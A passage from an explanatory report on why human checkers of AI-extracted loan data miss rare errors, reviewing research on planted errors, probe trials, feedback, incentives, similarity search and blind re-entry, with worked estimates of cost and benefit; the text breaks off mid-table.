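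Signal detection theory predicts that planted errors lead checkers to catch more real errors but also to raise more false alarms. The ideal checker from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 3 and both kinds of mistake treated as equally bad, misses 51 percent of wrong values when 1 percent are wrong. If planted errors raise that share to 10 percent and the checker can't tell them from real ones, the ideal threshold for flagging a value falls and the checker misses 22 percent. In 10,000 fields with 100 real errors, it catches 29 more of the real errors, but false alarms rise from about 12 to about 115.

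According to Caruso and colleagues, earlier studies found a larger low-prevalence effect when people got feedback after every answer, and one explanation is that such feedback mostly confirms that nothing was wrong. Feedback given only on planted errors instead reminds the checker that errors exist.

### Seven experiments and one clear success

In 2007 Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues published seven experiments on ways to stop people missing rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker's summary in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), only inserting periods in which targets were common helped. They list five methods that did not: having two people search together, forcing people to answer more slowly, adding frequent targets to help people find rare ones, mixing categories of target with different frequencies, and putting several targets in one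 display.

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the same experiments and mentions a partial exception. People found a rare tool more often when another kind of tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44 percent of the displays did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1 percent. Extra targets seem to have helped only when they belonged to the same category as the rare one.

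The successful experiment used simulated X-rays of luggage. Participants first practised on 300 bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags without feedback, and 2 percent of these contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags each among these bags. Half of the bags in each burst contained a target, and participants got feedback on every bag in the burst.

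Participants did not miss a larger share of targets in the 2 percent bags than in the bursts, so the low-prevalence effect had disappeared. They also raised more false alarms while their sensitivity stayed about the same, so the bursts had moved only their decision threshold. The treatment was intensive, with 200 targets in the bursts compared with 20 in the ordinary bags.

Wolfe's group later tried a burst on 125 newly trained airport screeners checking simulated bags. Chen and Howe report that the screeners became readier to report a threat during the burst and stayed readier in the low-prevalence bags that followed. Their sensitivity also rose. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because the burst was the fourth of five blocks for every screener.

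A burst had the same effect on cytologists, lowering their threshold and raising their sensitivity. Chen and Howe suggest that bursts only restore sensitivity that rarity has reduced. Rarity had reduced it for the screeners and cytologists but not for the volunteers in 2007.

Chen and Howe estimate that the effect lasts only a few dozen trials. For a checker who compares ten fields a minute, that is about five minutes if a trial corresponds to one field, but it might be two or three hours if a trial corresponds to a whole payslip of 40 fields.

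### Scattering the targets through the work

An organisation can spread single planted targets through the work instead of interrupting it with a burst. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students, reported in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). They added displays, called probes, that each contained a target. After the student answered a probe, a red circle marked the target for three seconds. Students got no feedback on the ordinary displays, and the researchers measured detection only on those.

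In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in displays of twelve shapes. Each student searched one block of 250 displays, 10 percent of which contained a T, and another block of the same kind with 50 extra displays. For about half of the students, the extra displays came in a burst in the middle of the block, and half of those displays contained a T. For the other students, the extra displays were probes scattered at random through the block.

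Students found more of the ordinary targets when they had the extra displays, and scattering the displays worked as well as showing them in a burst. They rarely raised false alarms in any condition (under 2.2 percent). They also took longer to decide that a display had no target, 2.99 seconds on average compared with 2.76, which suggests they searched more thoroughly.

#### When the planted target doesn't match

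The second experiment is the most important for anyone choosing which errors to plant. In it, 160 students looked for two targets at once, a T and an O, among Ls and Qs. Each target appeared in 10 percent of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers added 50 probes and varied how many of them contained each target. In the table below, the middle column is calculated from the number of displays, and the last column gives the average gain in detection divided by how much that gain varied between students.

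| Share of probes with this target | Share of all displays with this target, probes included | Standardised gain in detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 12.5% | 0.25 (borderline) |
| 50% | 20% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 27.5% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 32.5% | 0.82 |

The more often a target appeared in the probes, the more the students improved at finding it. (The 50 percent row looks out of order partly because it averages over both targets, which reduces the noise.) When all the probes contained the other target, students did not get better at finding the one that was never planted, although they again searched more carefully and took longer to say that a display was empty.

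One reason, shown in the middle column, is that adding probes with one target makes the other target rarer. A student whose probes all contained a T saw an O in 7.5 percent of displays, down from 10 percent.

#### What the students' eyes did

In their third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 students. Each display had 24 shapes, and the probes contained one target four times as often as the other. Detection of the ordinary targets rose from 68.0 to 75.6 percent. Students improved reliably on both targets, though more on the frequently probed one, so the benefit spread a little to the other target when it also appeared in some probes.

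Most of the gain came from a drop in targets that students never looked at, from 17.8 to 12.5 percent of the displays with a target. The probes did not reliably change how often students looked straight at a target without recognising it. In displays without a target, students looked at about 16 or 17 of the 24 shapes with or without probes, but those whose probes usually contained an O favoured the Qs for about the first twelve glances.

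#### Whether the feedback matters

In the fourth experiment, 81 students saw the same uneven mixture of probes, but only about half got feedback on the probes. For the others, a probe looked like any other display. Detection of the frequently probed target rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent across both groups. Feedback did not reliably change the gain, so the probes seem to work mainly by making a target appear more common.

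Feedback may help the benefit spread, because students improved slightly on the less frequently probed target only when they received feedback. One explanation is that a planted target can't change how common students think targets are unless they notice it. They missed about 30 percent of the probes, and the red circle ensures that they see those too.

Another reason Becker and colleagues recommend feedback is that students who got it found 75.1 percent of targets, while the others found 68.0 percent. These averages include the block without probes, in which nobody got feedback, and the gap was not reliably larger in the block with probes. Some of the gap may be a difference between the two groups of about 40 students rather than an effect of feedback.

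All four experiments used simple shapes, and the ordinary targets were ten times as common as wrong values are in data that is 99 percent accurate. Students raised so few false alarms that the researchers couldn't calculate d′ or the decision threshold. The task was therefore easier than the luggage search, where common targets led to more false alarms.

### Choosing which errors to plant

Changed digits are probably the wrong planted errors to rely on in a document queue, even though they are the easiest to plant because a script can produce thousands. Participants in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues caught far more altered digits than values that broke a rule, so planted digits would give checkers practice at finding the errors they already catch best.

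If the planted errors are all changed digits, they could also teach checkers only to compare digits with the page. That check misses a due date in the invoice-date field, because the same digits are on the page. Suppose 10,000 fields contain 100 real errors, 20 of which are values from the wrong place. After the organisation plants 900 changed digits, values from the wrong place fall from a fifth of all errors to a fiftieth, and a checker could reasonably conclude that they hardly ever happen.

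The analogy with the probe study is limited because its students had to find a shape in a crowd, and the probes affected where they looked first. A checker already knows which field to look at. If checkers miss errors mainly because they accept plausible values without opening the source, any planted error that they can catch only by opening it might help them catch all kinds of error, though nobody has tested this.

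Planted errors needn't be exact copies of real ones. In the 2007 luggage experiment, people searched for guns and knives, and the weapons in the bursts were different examples from those in the ordinary bags. Becker and colleagues think varied guns, knives and bombs might make people better at finding weapons of any kind, though they have tested only letters. For documents, the cautious choice is a mixture of wrong-cell values, rule errors, invented values in blank fields and deleted rows, weighted towards the kinds that a second check shows the first checkers missed. Choosing from errors that checkers have already corrected would favour the kinds they find easily.

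### Threat images at airports

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners during real work with threat image projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the image, the system immediately identifies it as a test. Airports use the results to train screeners and monitor their individual performance. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training.

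The field evidence that planting images improves detection is encouraging but limited. Becker and colleagues cite work by Catchpole and colleagues, which found that detection rose at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. Screeners said the system made the job more engaging. Becker and colleagues give no figure for the size of the gain, and airports that adopt such a system early may differ from others in staff, training or equipment. They also note that performance data on the system are classified, so it is hard to learn whether anyone has tested different images or rates of planting.

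A screener can also score well on planted images and still miss real weapons if the planted images are easier to spot or look artificial. Scores on planted images alone therefore can't measure how well screeners detect things that people have actually packed.

### Catch trials against a second reader

Chen and Howe wanted to know whether planted cancers could replace a second radiologist. Breast Screen Victoria, a screening service in Australia, has two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. In Chen and Howe's alternative, one person reads each image, and the time saved is used for extra images that always contain a target, which they call catch trials.

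Chen and Howe tested this in the laboratory, mostly with students. In both methods, 4 percent of the real images contained a target. Catch trials raised the share to 44 percent, which works out to about 71 extra images for every 100 real ones. Chen and Howe told the participants why the extra images were there, because a clinic couldn't deceive its radiologists. Participants got feedback only on the catch trials, and other people reviewed the images that participants marked.

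The first experiment used a faint T on a noisy background, with similar Ls as decoys. The second used discs with fuzzy edges, meant to resemble malignant tumours, and discs with sharp edges as the harmless ones. Chen and Howe expressed their results as odds:

| Did catch trials give a higher result than double screening? | Letters | Discs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of targets found | 9 to 1 in favour | 9 to 1 in favour |
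| False alarms | 6 to 1 in favour | over 1,000 to 1 in favour |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.2 to 1 in favour | 0.85 to 1, about even |

With the discs, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20 percent, and participants were no better at telling targets from harmless discs. Chen and Howe concluded that they couldn't recommend a clinical trial.

The experiments were small, with seven pairs of initial readers in each, so odds of 3 to 1 are weak evidence either way. They also compared catch trials with a second reader, which is a harder standard to beat than one person working alone. A lender with one checker per document would need the comparison with a person working alone. False alarms are also a bigger problem for a screening service than for a lender, whose checker can often settle a doubt by rereading the page. But a false alarm rate of 20 percent would still send a checker back to the page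 about 2,000 times in 10,000 fields.

The results agree with the main finding of the 2007 luggage experiment, that planting more targets mostly makes people readier to report one when targets are hard to tell from harmless items. On a bad scan, planted errors would probably lead checkers to catch more errors but also to question more correct values.

### Telling people they miss more than they do

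If planted errors work by making errors seem common, an organisation could instead falsely tell checkers that they had missed some. Schwark and colleagues tried this in a letter search, telling participants that they had missed a target on 20 percent of the displays they had correctly called empty. Participants then found more of the real targets and raised more false alarms. But they also won points for right answers and lost points for wrong ones, so the effect of the false feedback cannot be separated from the effect of the points.

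Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested feedback without points. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added by image editing. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20 percent of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40 percent. Another group read that they were missing about 16.5 percent. A control group got no feedback. Everyone in a group got the same figures, regardless of how they had performed.

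People who were told they were doing badly missed far fewer cancers than the control group, but they raised more false alarms and took longer before calling a scan clear. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell scans with cancer from clear ones, did not change. Telling people they were doing well had no effect. Those told they were doing badly also reported putting in less effort than the others, even though they searched for longer. An organisation that surveyed its checkers about motivation might therefore misjudge who was checking carefully.

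In a second experiment, Kunar and colleagues tried to reduce missed cancers without increasing false alarms. They told 20 people that they were missing too many cancers (about 40 percent) and wrongly flagging too many clear scans (about 16.5 percent, when most people flagged 5 percent). A control group of 20 again got no feedback. The people given feedback raised more false alarms than the control group, although the message should have encouraged fewer. They missed somewhat fewer cancers, but chance could explain the difference.

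These experiments support the view that expectations drive much of the low-prevalence effect, because the images stayed the same. Their false feedback is a poor model for an office, though. Each experiment lasted a single session, whereas checkers who compare notes over months will discover that the software gives everyone the same bad score, and may then distrust its true reports too. Planted errors also make false scores unnecessary, because if a checker misses 30 percent of them, the true figure is alarming enough.

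### How many errors a batch of documents would need

An organisation has to plant many errors to raise prevalence substantially. For example, 250 payslips with 40 fields each contain 10,000 fields, of which 1 percent might already be wrong. The table shows how many correct values the organisation would then have to replace with wrong ones, assuming that all errors fall at random.

| Share of fields wrong after planting | Planted errors | Planted errors for each real one | Payslips with at least one error |
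|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 2% | 100 | 1 | 55% |
| 5% | 400 | 4 | 87% |
| 10% | 900 | 9 | 99% |

At a 10 percent error rate, nearly every payslip contains an error, and the average payslip has four. Staff would be checking data much worse than anything the software produces.

If a checker catches 80 percent of the 900 planted errors and spends half a minute correcting each, the corrections take six hours, compared with about 17 hours to read 10,000 fields at 600 an hour. In the third and fourth probe experiments, students found six to eight more targets in every hundred. With a gain of that size on 100 real errors, each extra error caught would take 45 to 60 minutes of corrections. That is more time than it would save if an escaped error takes up 25 minutes, as in the earlier payslip example. The gap between drivers who were shown hazards in 1 percent of clips and those shown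 them in 10 percent was larger, about 20 in every hundred. If checkers gained that much, each extra error would take about 18 minutes, and the planting would save slightly more time than it took.

Far fewer planted errors might be enough if checkers judge whole payslips instead of single fields. Planting one error in each of 63 randomly chosen payslips would bring the share of payslips with an error to half of all 250. Nobody knows whether checkers respond to the error rate per payslip or per field, so it makes sense to try the smaller number first.

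### Getting the planted errors out again

Every planted error, including those the checker missed, has to be removed before anyone uses the data. If a software fault left 1 percent of the 900 planted errors in place, nine would remain, more than the six to eight extra real errors that planting might catch.

Airports avoid this problem because the planted gun exists only on the screen. An extraction form can likewise show the checker a false value without ever saving it, while the machine's own value stays in the database. Loan decisions and payments would still have to wait until the software had finished with the batch, in case another system read the false value from the screen.

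A planted error also hides the machine's value, which still needs checking. About nine of the 900 hidden values would be wrong. When the checker catches a planted error and types the right value from the page, the organisation can check the machine's value by comparing the two. When the checker misses the planted error, the machine's value remains unchecked, and somebody else must check it. With 180 planted errors missed, that adds 180 fields to check.

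Old payslips with settled answers avoid both problems because no live value is involved, but they add work. To put an error in half of all the payslips in the queue, an organisation would need to add about 84 old ones to the 250, each with a planted error, which is a third more to check. It would also have to change the dates and names convincingly and protect the personal details of people whose applications have closed.

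### Recognisable plants and informed staff

If checkers learn to recognise planted errors, they can catch nearly all of them and still miss real ones. The measured miss rate is then low, but it no longer shows how often checkers miss real errors. Planted errors would be easy to recognise if a script always swapped two neighbouring digits, or if a year-old payslip appeared in a queue of new ones.

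The marks that show where each value came from also give away planted errors. When software takes a date from the wrong line, its mark usually points to that line. If the organisers plant a wrong date but leave the mark on the right line, the error is much easier to catch, because the planted date visibly differs from the marked one. To avoid this, they would have to move the mark as well.

Planted errors are harder to recognise when few are added at a time. No radiologist in the study by Evans and colleagues reported recognising a planted mammogram, but the researchers had added them slowly. An organisation can check whether its checkers have learned to spot planted errors by comparing the miss rate on those errors with the miss rate from a random re-check of accepted values. If checkers miss 5 percent of the planted errors and 30 percent of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy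 or too familiar.

Telling staff that the queue contains planted errors probably does little harm, as long as they don't know which values are false. Participants in Chen and Howe's experiments knew about the catch trials and their purpose, and they still became more willing to report a target.

How managers use the results may matter more. A checker whose job depends on the monthly score has a strong incentive to learn what the planted errors look like and tell colleagues. A score based on eight or ten planted errors also depends mostly on luck.

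### What the advice to banks rests on

Banks are already hearing that they should do this. Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker, suggests that companies periodically inject errors into AI output, track whether reviewers catch them and share the results anonymously with the whole team. Coney also recommends auditing output for errors that reviewers missed, and asking reviewers how confident they are before and after they check. Coney sees high confidence combined with low accuracy as a sign of complacency.

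The article reports no test of any of this in a bank. The evidence for planting errors comes from searches for letters, luggage and tumours, and from airports, whose results are mostly secret. The closest evidence from a working operation is Epping and colleagues' study of paid labellers. When more of the cells that came with feedback were cancerous, these labellers too missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. But the cells were hard to judge, and 20 percent of those in the real work were cancerous.

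A lender could test whether planted errors reduce misses in its own queue by giving them to only some checkers, then re-checking the accepted values for real errors. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30 to 22 percent, it would need about 470 real errors in each group. If 1 percent of values are wrong, it would have to re-check about 47,000 fields per group.

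## Warnings, pay, pace and a different question

An organisation may not want to put false values in its loan data, even if it carefully removes them afterwards. Several cheaper remedies leave the queue unchanged. Managers can warn checkers, pay them differently, change the pace of work, choose other people for the job or ask a different question about each page.

### Warning people about errors

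Warning people about the low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to remove it. *Manipulating Processing Biases to Mitigate the Low Prevalence Effect* (Celani and Guevara Pinto, 2024) reports that the effect persisted when Wolfe's group explicitly warned people about it in 2007. Celani and Guevara Pinto tried a subtler approach, mixing a search for Ts among Ls with a task in which people judged either a large number or a small one. People looked at more places in the search displays after judging small numbers than after judging large ones, but the low-prevalence effect was just as large.

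A warning about the machine is different, because it concerns how far to trust a suggested answer. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians and judged whether tissue samples showed a disease by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An imaginary AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with one particular 60/40 mixture of cells. Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI, to show whether they had picked up its mistake.

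The table gives people's error rate on samples with that mixture. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two groups of nearly equal size.

| Experiment and message | With the AI's advice | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| First, "20% of the recommendations are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First, "80% of the recommendations are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First, no figure | 29% | 19% |
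| Second, general warning that AI can err | 17% | about 14% |
| Second, no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Third, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Third, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third, general warning but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The warning worked in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with new people, it made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice, and a checker looking at prefilled values is always being given advice. The remaining benefit came later, when the AI was off, and the evidence for it is indirect. People who had read the warning did about as well as people who had never had the AI's help, and those who had used the AI without a warning did worse than people who had never had its help. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably from each other.

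Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate rather than the accuracy. The result of their first experiment was in that direction, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could easily have been due to chance. Knowing the error rate also didn't protect people from bad advice. Those who were given no figure followed it most often, although they estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22 percent of the time, close to the true 17 percent.

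None of this tests the low-prevalence effect, because the AI's error rate never changed. At 99 percent accuracy, an honest warning would put the error rate at 1 percent, which may reassure checkers more than it alarms them. Ishibashi and Kita (2014), in *Probability cueing influences miss rate and decision criterion in visual searches*, found that cues about how likely a target was changed how many targets people missed and how soon they gave up. A lender could therefore give the error rate per document instead. If a payslip has 40 fields, 99 percent accuracy means that about one payslip in three contains a wrong value. Putting it that way leads a checker to expect far more errors, though nobody has compared the two messages.

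### Telling people that the work matters

Kunar and colleagues also tested appeals to motivation in three experiments, with 20 people per group and targets in 4 percent of displays. In the first, people looked for a T among Ls, and one group began by signing a pledge to search as well as they could. That group missed fewer Ts and had higher sensitivity than a group that signed nothing. The improvement may not have come from signing, because above the pledge was a paragraph about cancer and weapons that stressed how important it was to find the target, and the other group never saw it.

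The same pledge made no difference when people searched mammograms for cancer. Kunar and colleagues suggest that medical images already motivate people, so a pledge adds little. But more motivation did help in the last experiment. Some people read an emotive account of missed diagnoses, including a statement that their effort might help save lives. They missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral account, with no reliable rise in false alarms.

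Checking payslips is more like searching for Ts and Ls than reading mammograms, so reminding checkers what a wrong account number does to an applicant might help, and it is easy to try. But each experiment took place in a single session, and the reminder may lose its effect within days.

### Paying for rare finds

In theory, a reward for catching rare targets should offset their rarity, because a miss forfeits the reward. People do adjust to the reward, but not enough to offset the rarity.

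Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, had people look for three household objects, such as a kettle or a helmet, among eight pictures. Half of the displays contained one of the three. Of these, 70 percent contained one object, 20 percent another and 10 percent the last, so the rarest appeared in one display in twenty. Correct answers within a second earned points, which counted as tickets in a lottery for three prizes of £25.

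In one experiment, the rare object earned 7 points, the middle one 2 and the common one 1. The common object appeared seven times as often as the rare one, so the two were worth the same total over the session. Someone who cared only about points would have looked equally hard for both. People still missed the rare object more often and took longer to find it.

Another 36 people did the same task for a flat 2 points per answer. The published estimates imply that the odds of missing the rare object were about 7.4 times the odds of missing the common one under flat pay and about 3.8 times under unequal pay, so unequal pay roughly halved the effect of rarity on the odds. The comparison was exploratory and used different groups of people, and only one of the two tests reported for misses was statistically significant. Part of the reduction could also come from people caring less about the common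 object when it earned only one point.

Hadjipanayi and colleagues describe earlier work by Navalpakkam's group in which larger rewards for correct detection restored performance on rare targets, but they also cite two studies that found otherwise.

For a lender, what a bonus rewards matters more than its size. In the emissions experiment, the bonus went to the most accurate participants and had no effect. If 99 percent of values are right, a bonus for overall accuracy pays a checker who never opens the source. A bonus per confirmed error avoids this, but pay for speed works against it. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer told American Banker that people rewarded for speeding through a process will probably defer to the AI.

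Suppose a checker earns $2 per payslip. Working carefully, the checker gets through 15 payslips an hour and catches 80 percent of the six wrong values in them. The same person can skim 20 an hour and catch half of the eight wrong values. Skimming earns $10 more an hour and catches only 0.8 fewer errors, so a bonus would have to exceed $12.50 per error caught for careful work to pay better. Dropping the payment per document would probably be cheaper.

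### Slower work, split screens and breaks

Slowing people down has mostly failed to help in difficult searches. Later studies did not confirm the early result that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect. Splitting up the search hasn't helped either. Peltier and Becker describe a 2010 study in which Kunar, Rich and Wolfe showed half of the items in a display and added the other half one second later. People found no more of the rare targets, whether the halves occupied separate areas or were mixed together.

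The document equivalent would be a form that shows 20 fields, then the next 20. That could help a checker who tends to neglect the bottom of a long form, which is a different problem. But it could backfire if checkers set their expectations by the screen, because errors would look rarer. At 99 percent accuracy per field, 33 percent of 40-field payslips contain an error, but only 18 percent of the 20-field halves do.

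Breaks relieve tiredness, but rarity makes even rested people miss more. In the mammogram experiment with the emotive message, everyone could rest for as long as they liked after each 100 scans, and those who read the neutral text still missed more cancers. The experiment had no group without breaks, so it can't show whether they helped. An office has good reasons to give its checkers breaks, but it shouldn't expect them to cure the low-prevalence effect.

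### Choosing the people

People vary widely in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite a study by Schwark and colleagues in which three of 40 people found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them.

Their own study tried to predict who would do well. They had 141 students search for a T among 24 shapes, once with a T in half of the displays and once with a T in a tenth. The students found 58 percent of the common Ts and 40 percent of the rare ones. They also took four short tests:

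- remembering the colours of squares after a brief glance, which measures visual working memory
- pressing a key whenever an X followed an A in a long stream of letters, which measures vigilance
- responding to a square after an arrow had pointed to the right or wrong side, which measures how quickly attention shifts
- a 20-question personality questionnaire

Five measures together explained about 52 percent of the differences in how well students found rare targets: their score with common targets, working memory, vigilance, attention and introversion. None of the five was associated with more false alarms, and students with better scores on the first two tended to make fewer. Most of the better performers also searched for longer before deciding there was no T.

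The strongest predictor of people's scores with rare targets was their scores with common ones. The correlation was 0.67, which accounts for about 45 percent of the differences between people. The other four measures add only seven or eight percentage points, and introversion is far too weak a predictor to justify hiring by personality.

If scores follow a bell curve, selecting the half of the students who did best with common targets would raise the average share of rare targets found from 40 to about 51 percent. That would recover more than half of the 18 percentage points lost to rarity, without changing the task. The estimate assumes that the link between finding common and rare targets holds in new people, which Peltier and Becker did not test. The students were also searching for letters rather than checking data.

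A test in which half the values are wrong is attractive because it is quick. To show a candidate 27 wrong values, the number of rare targets each student had, a lender would need 54 fields. At 1 percent prevalence it would need 2,700, which would take four and a half hours to check at 600 fields an hour. But a candidate who sees errors that often will look at the source every time. The test could therefore identify people who misread digits or don't know the rules, but not those who stop looking after a week of correct values.

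### Naming the item most like a target

Of these remedies, changing the question produced the most striking result. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (2022), people either searched in the usual way, saying whether a target was there, or used "similarity search", picking the item most like the target in every display, whether or not it contained one. Similarity search required no training.

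The researchers ran three experiments, with 41, 40 and 44 adults. The usual instructions produced strong low-prevalence effects. With similarity search on the same displays, the researchers could not detect the effect in any of the experiments. Groups of about 40 could miss a modest effect, so "eliminated" may be too strong, but a sharp reduction in all three experiments is unlikely to be chance.

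The method removes most of the ways rarity can do harm. People can't answer "no", so they can't fall into the habit of saying it or use it to stop searching a display early. They also don't have to decide how much evidence is enough, because they just pick whatever looks most like a T.

The drawback is that picking the T counts as finding it, even if the person would have said it wasn't a T. The preprint *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect* tested what happens when people also have to decide whether the object they picked is a target. Participants looked for a T among shapes that closely resembled one and clicked on the most T-like object. Some also answered whether it was a true T, and they were less likely to call true Ts true when these were rare. In a second experiment, people watched road videos, clicked on the most hazardous location and said whether a driver would need to respond.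 They located hazards equally well whether these were rare or common, but the low-prevalence effect returned in their yes-or-no answers.

Similarity search therefore helps people find the suspicious item but does not help them act on it. In the same way, the paid labellers who judged blood cells gave probability estimates containing evidence that was missing from their yes-or-no answers.

#### A version for documents

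Nobody has tested similarity search on documents, so this is a proposal. After reading a payslip, the checker would have to click the field most likely to be wrong, or "a missing row", even if every field looked right. The checker would then retype that value from the page, and the software would compare it with the extracted value. This would remove the yes-or-no answer at the point where the preprint found that the effect returns.

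Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of the gain. Take the checker with a sensitivity of 3 from the earlier example, and suppose that the checker forms an impression of every field and clicks on the one with the highest *x*. If a payslip has 40 fields and one is wrong, the chance of clicking on it is

∫ φ(*x* − 3) Φ(*x*)³⁹ d*x* ≈ 0.78

where φ is the height of the bell curve and Φ(*x*)³⁹ is the chance that all 39 correct fields look less suspicious. Prevalence does not appear in the expression.

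In 1,000 payslips with 400 wrong values, this checker would click on about 268 of the wrong values. The ideal checker who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches about 195. But catching the additional errors means retyping 1,000 values instead of looking again at about 240 flagged fields. At half a minute each, that adds just over six hours of work for 73 more errors, or about five minutes per error, well under the 25 minutes lost to an escaped error in the earlier example.

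The new question has two limits. One click per page can never catch more than one error on that page, and 69 of the 400 errors are second or later errors on the same payslip. The question also helps by making the checker more suspicious, not by making errors easier to see. A checker who flagged the same number of fields, but could flag several on one page and none on another, would catch about 81 percent of the errors, compared with 67 percent for one click per page. An organisation that could make its checkers that suspicious by other means wouldn't need the new question.

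The bigger doubt is whether people would compare all 40 fields. In a picture, an item that looks like a T tends to catch the eye, but a plausible wrong value doesn't. A checker in a hurry could click on the longest number every time and submit the form. Retyping that value would add work and catch few errors. A trial would have to record which fields people click on and how many errors a random re-check still finds.

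### Proposals without any evidence

American Banker also collected untested advice for managers. Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews among teams, naming a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes in the checking, and periodically bringing in outside experts, who haven't grown complacent through familiarity. Patrick Hall suggests giving employees ownership of the work, so that the AI helps them with a task they sign off on.

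Rotation would bring in people who haven't yet learned how rare errors are, but the benefit might not last long. Peltier and Becker gave their students only 50 practice displays at each prevalence so that their thresholds could settle before measurement. If a payslip counts as one display, a new team checking 15 payslips an hour would have adjusted after about three hours. Teams that move between types of document would also lose their knowledge of each layout, which helps a checker notice a value from the wrong line.

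The idea of a weekly sceptic has a little indirect support, because people who were sceptical about AI caught more wrong values in the emissions experiment. But those people already held that attitude, and nobody knows whether giving someone the title for a week would produce it. Errors would also be rarer for the sceptic than for the first checker. If 0.3 percent of the accepted values are wrong, someone re-checking 600 values an hour would meet fewer than two errors an hour.

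Outside experts would face the same rare errors and prefilled values as the staff. They might still recognise mistakes that the staff now regard as normal, especially in fields where a rule must be applied. Ownership could even make checking worse if it leads people to rely more on the machine, as in the work on responsibility that Macnamara cites.

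## Blind re-entry, second checkers and queues with more errors

In blind re-entry, a typist copies each value from the source, such as a pay date from a payslip, without seeing the machine's answer. Because the typist isn't looking for mistakes, it makes no difference to the typist how rare they are. A program then compares the two sets of values. Where they differ, another person, the arbiter, checks the source and decides what the value should be.

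Suppose a batch has 10,000 fields, the machine and the typist each get 1 percent of them wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. The machine alone is wrong in 99 fields, the typist alone in another 99, and both in about one. The program therefore reports about 200 disagreements to the arbiter. The machine is wrong in about half of these, so the arbiter works at about 50 percent prevalence, compared with 1 percent in the whole batch.

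If the machine's error rate is *a* and the typist's is *b*, the machine is wrong in roughly *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the disagreements. If both rates fall to 0.1 percent, only 20 disagreements remain, but the machine is still wrong in half of them. If only the machine's rate falls that far, it is wrong in one disagreement in eleven, and the arbiter too begins to see machine errors rarely.

The arbiter also has an easier task. A checker who sees one prefilled value must decide whether it looks wrong enough to flag. The arbiter sees two values, nearly always one right and one wrong, and picks the better match. In signal detection theory, a person with sensitivity d′ and no bias towards either value picks correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), which is 98 percent for a d′ of 3 and 92 percent for a d′ of 2. If 1 percent of values are wrong, an ideal checker who treats misses and false alarms as equally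 bad misses 51 percent of the errors at a d′ of 3 and 90 percent at a d′ of 2. This comparison somewhat overstates the arbiter's advantage, because disagreements will cluster in fields that are hard to read.

The form should hide which value came from the software so that the arbiter is not biased towards it. An arbiter who has heard that the software is 99 percent accurate may side with it every time, although it is right in only half of these 200 fields.

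Blind re-entry also catches rows that the software dropped. A typist copying the deductions from a payslip types the missing one along with the rest, and the program reports an extra row.

### Typing against looking

Medical and psychological researchers have compared re-entering data with checking it by eye because their staff used to copy paper forms into databases. People entered the first values in these studies, so the results show how well each method finds copying errors but not how checkers treat machine-extracted values.

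Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues (2003), in *A comparison of error detection rates*, used 560 forms from a Japanese kidney transplant registry. The first typists got 358 of 104,720 fields wrong, or 0.34 percent, so errors were rarer than in extracted data that are 99 percent accurate. The researchers tried two ways of finding these errors. In one, an operator typed the forms again. In the other, one operator read the typed values aloud while another compared them with the form.

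| Share of errors found | Checked by a different operator | Checked by the same operator |
|---|---|---|
| Typing again | 88.3% | 69.0% |
| Reading aloud | 59.5% | 39.9% |

Even with a different operator, reading aloud missed four errors in ten. This is one of the few measurements of people checking values against real documents when far fewer than 1 percent of the values are wrong. It included no forms on which errors were common, so it can't show how many errors were missed because they were rare.

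Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, found an even larger gap. They had 195 students type 30 data sheets. Some typed everything twice, some compared their typing with the sheets by eye, and some did no checking. Those who compared by eye left about 30 times as many errors as those who typed twice, and did not do significantly better than those who did no checking.

Other experiments found a smaller advantage for double entry. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2015), checking by eye left at least twice as many errors as double entry, and reading aloud with a partner left about five times as many. The students in the 2011 experiment checked their own typing, which may partly explain why they found so few errors. Kawado and colleagues' operators also did worse on their own work.

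In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues planted errors in 20 data sheets and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Double entry was the most accurate method. Its failures occurred when students made the two sets of entries match each other instead of the data sheet, sometimes introducing new errors. The researchers suggest bringing in a new person as arbiter to settle the mismatches.

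### What 30 years of clinical data show

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, collected error rates from 93 papers published between 1978 and 2008 and pooled most of them.

| Method | Pooled error rate (95% confidence interval) | Range, errors per 10,000 fields |
|---|---|---|
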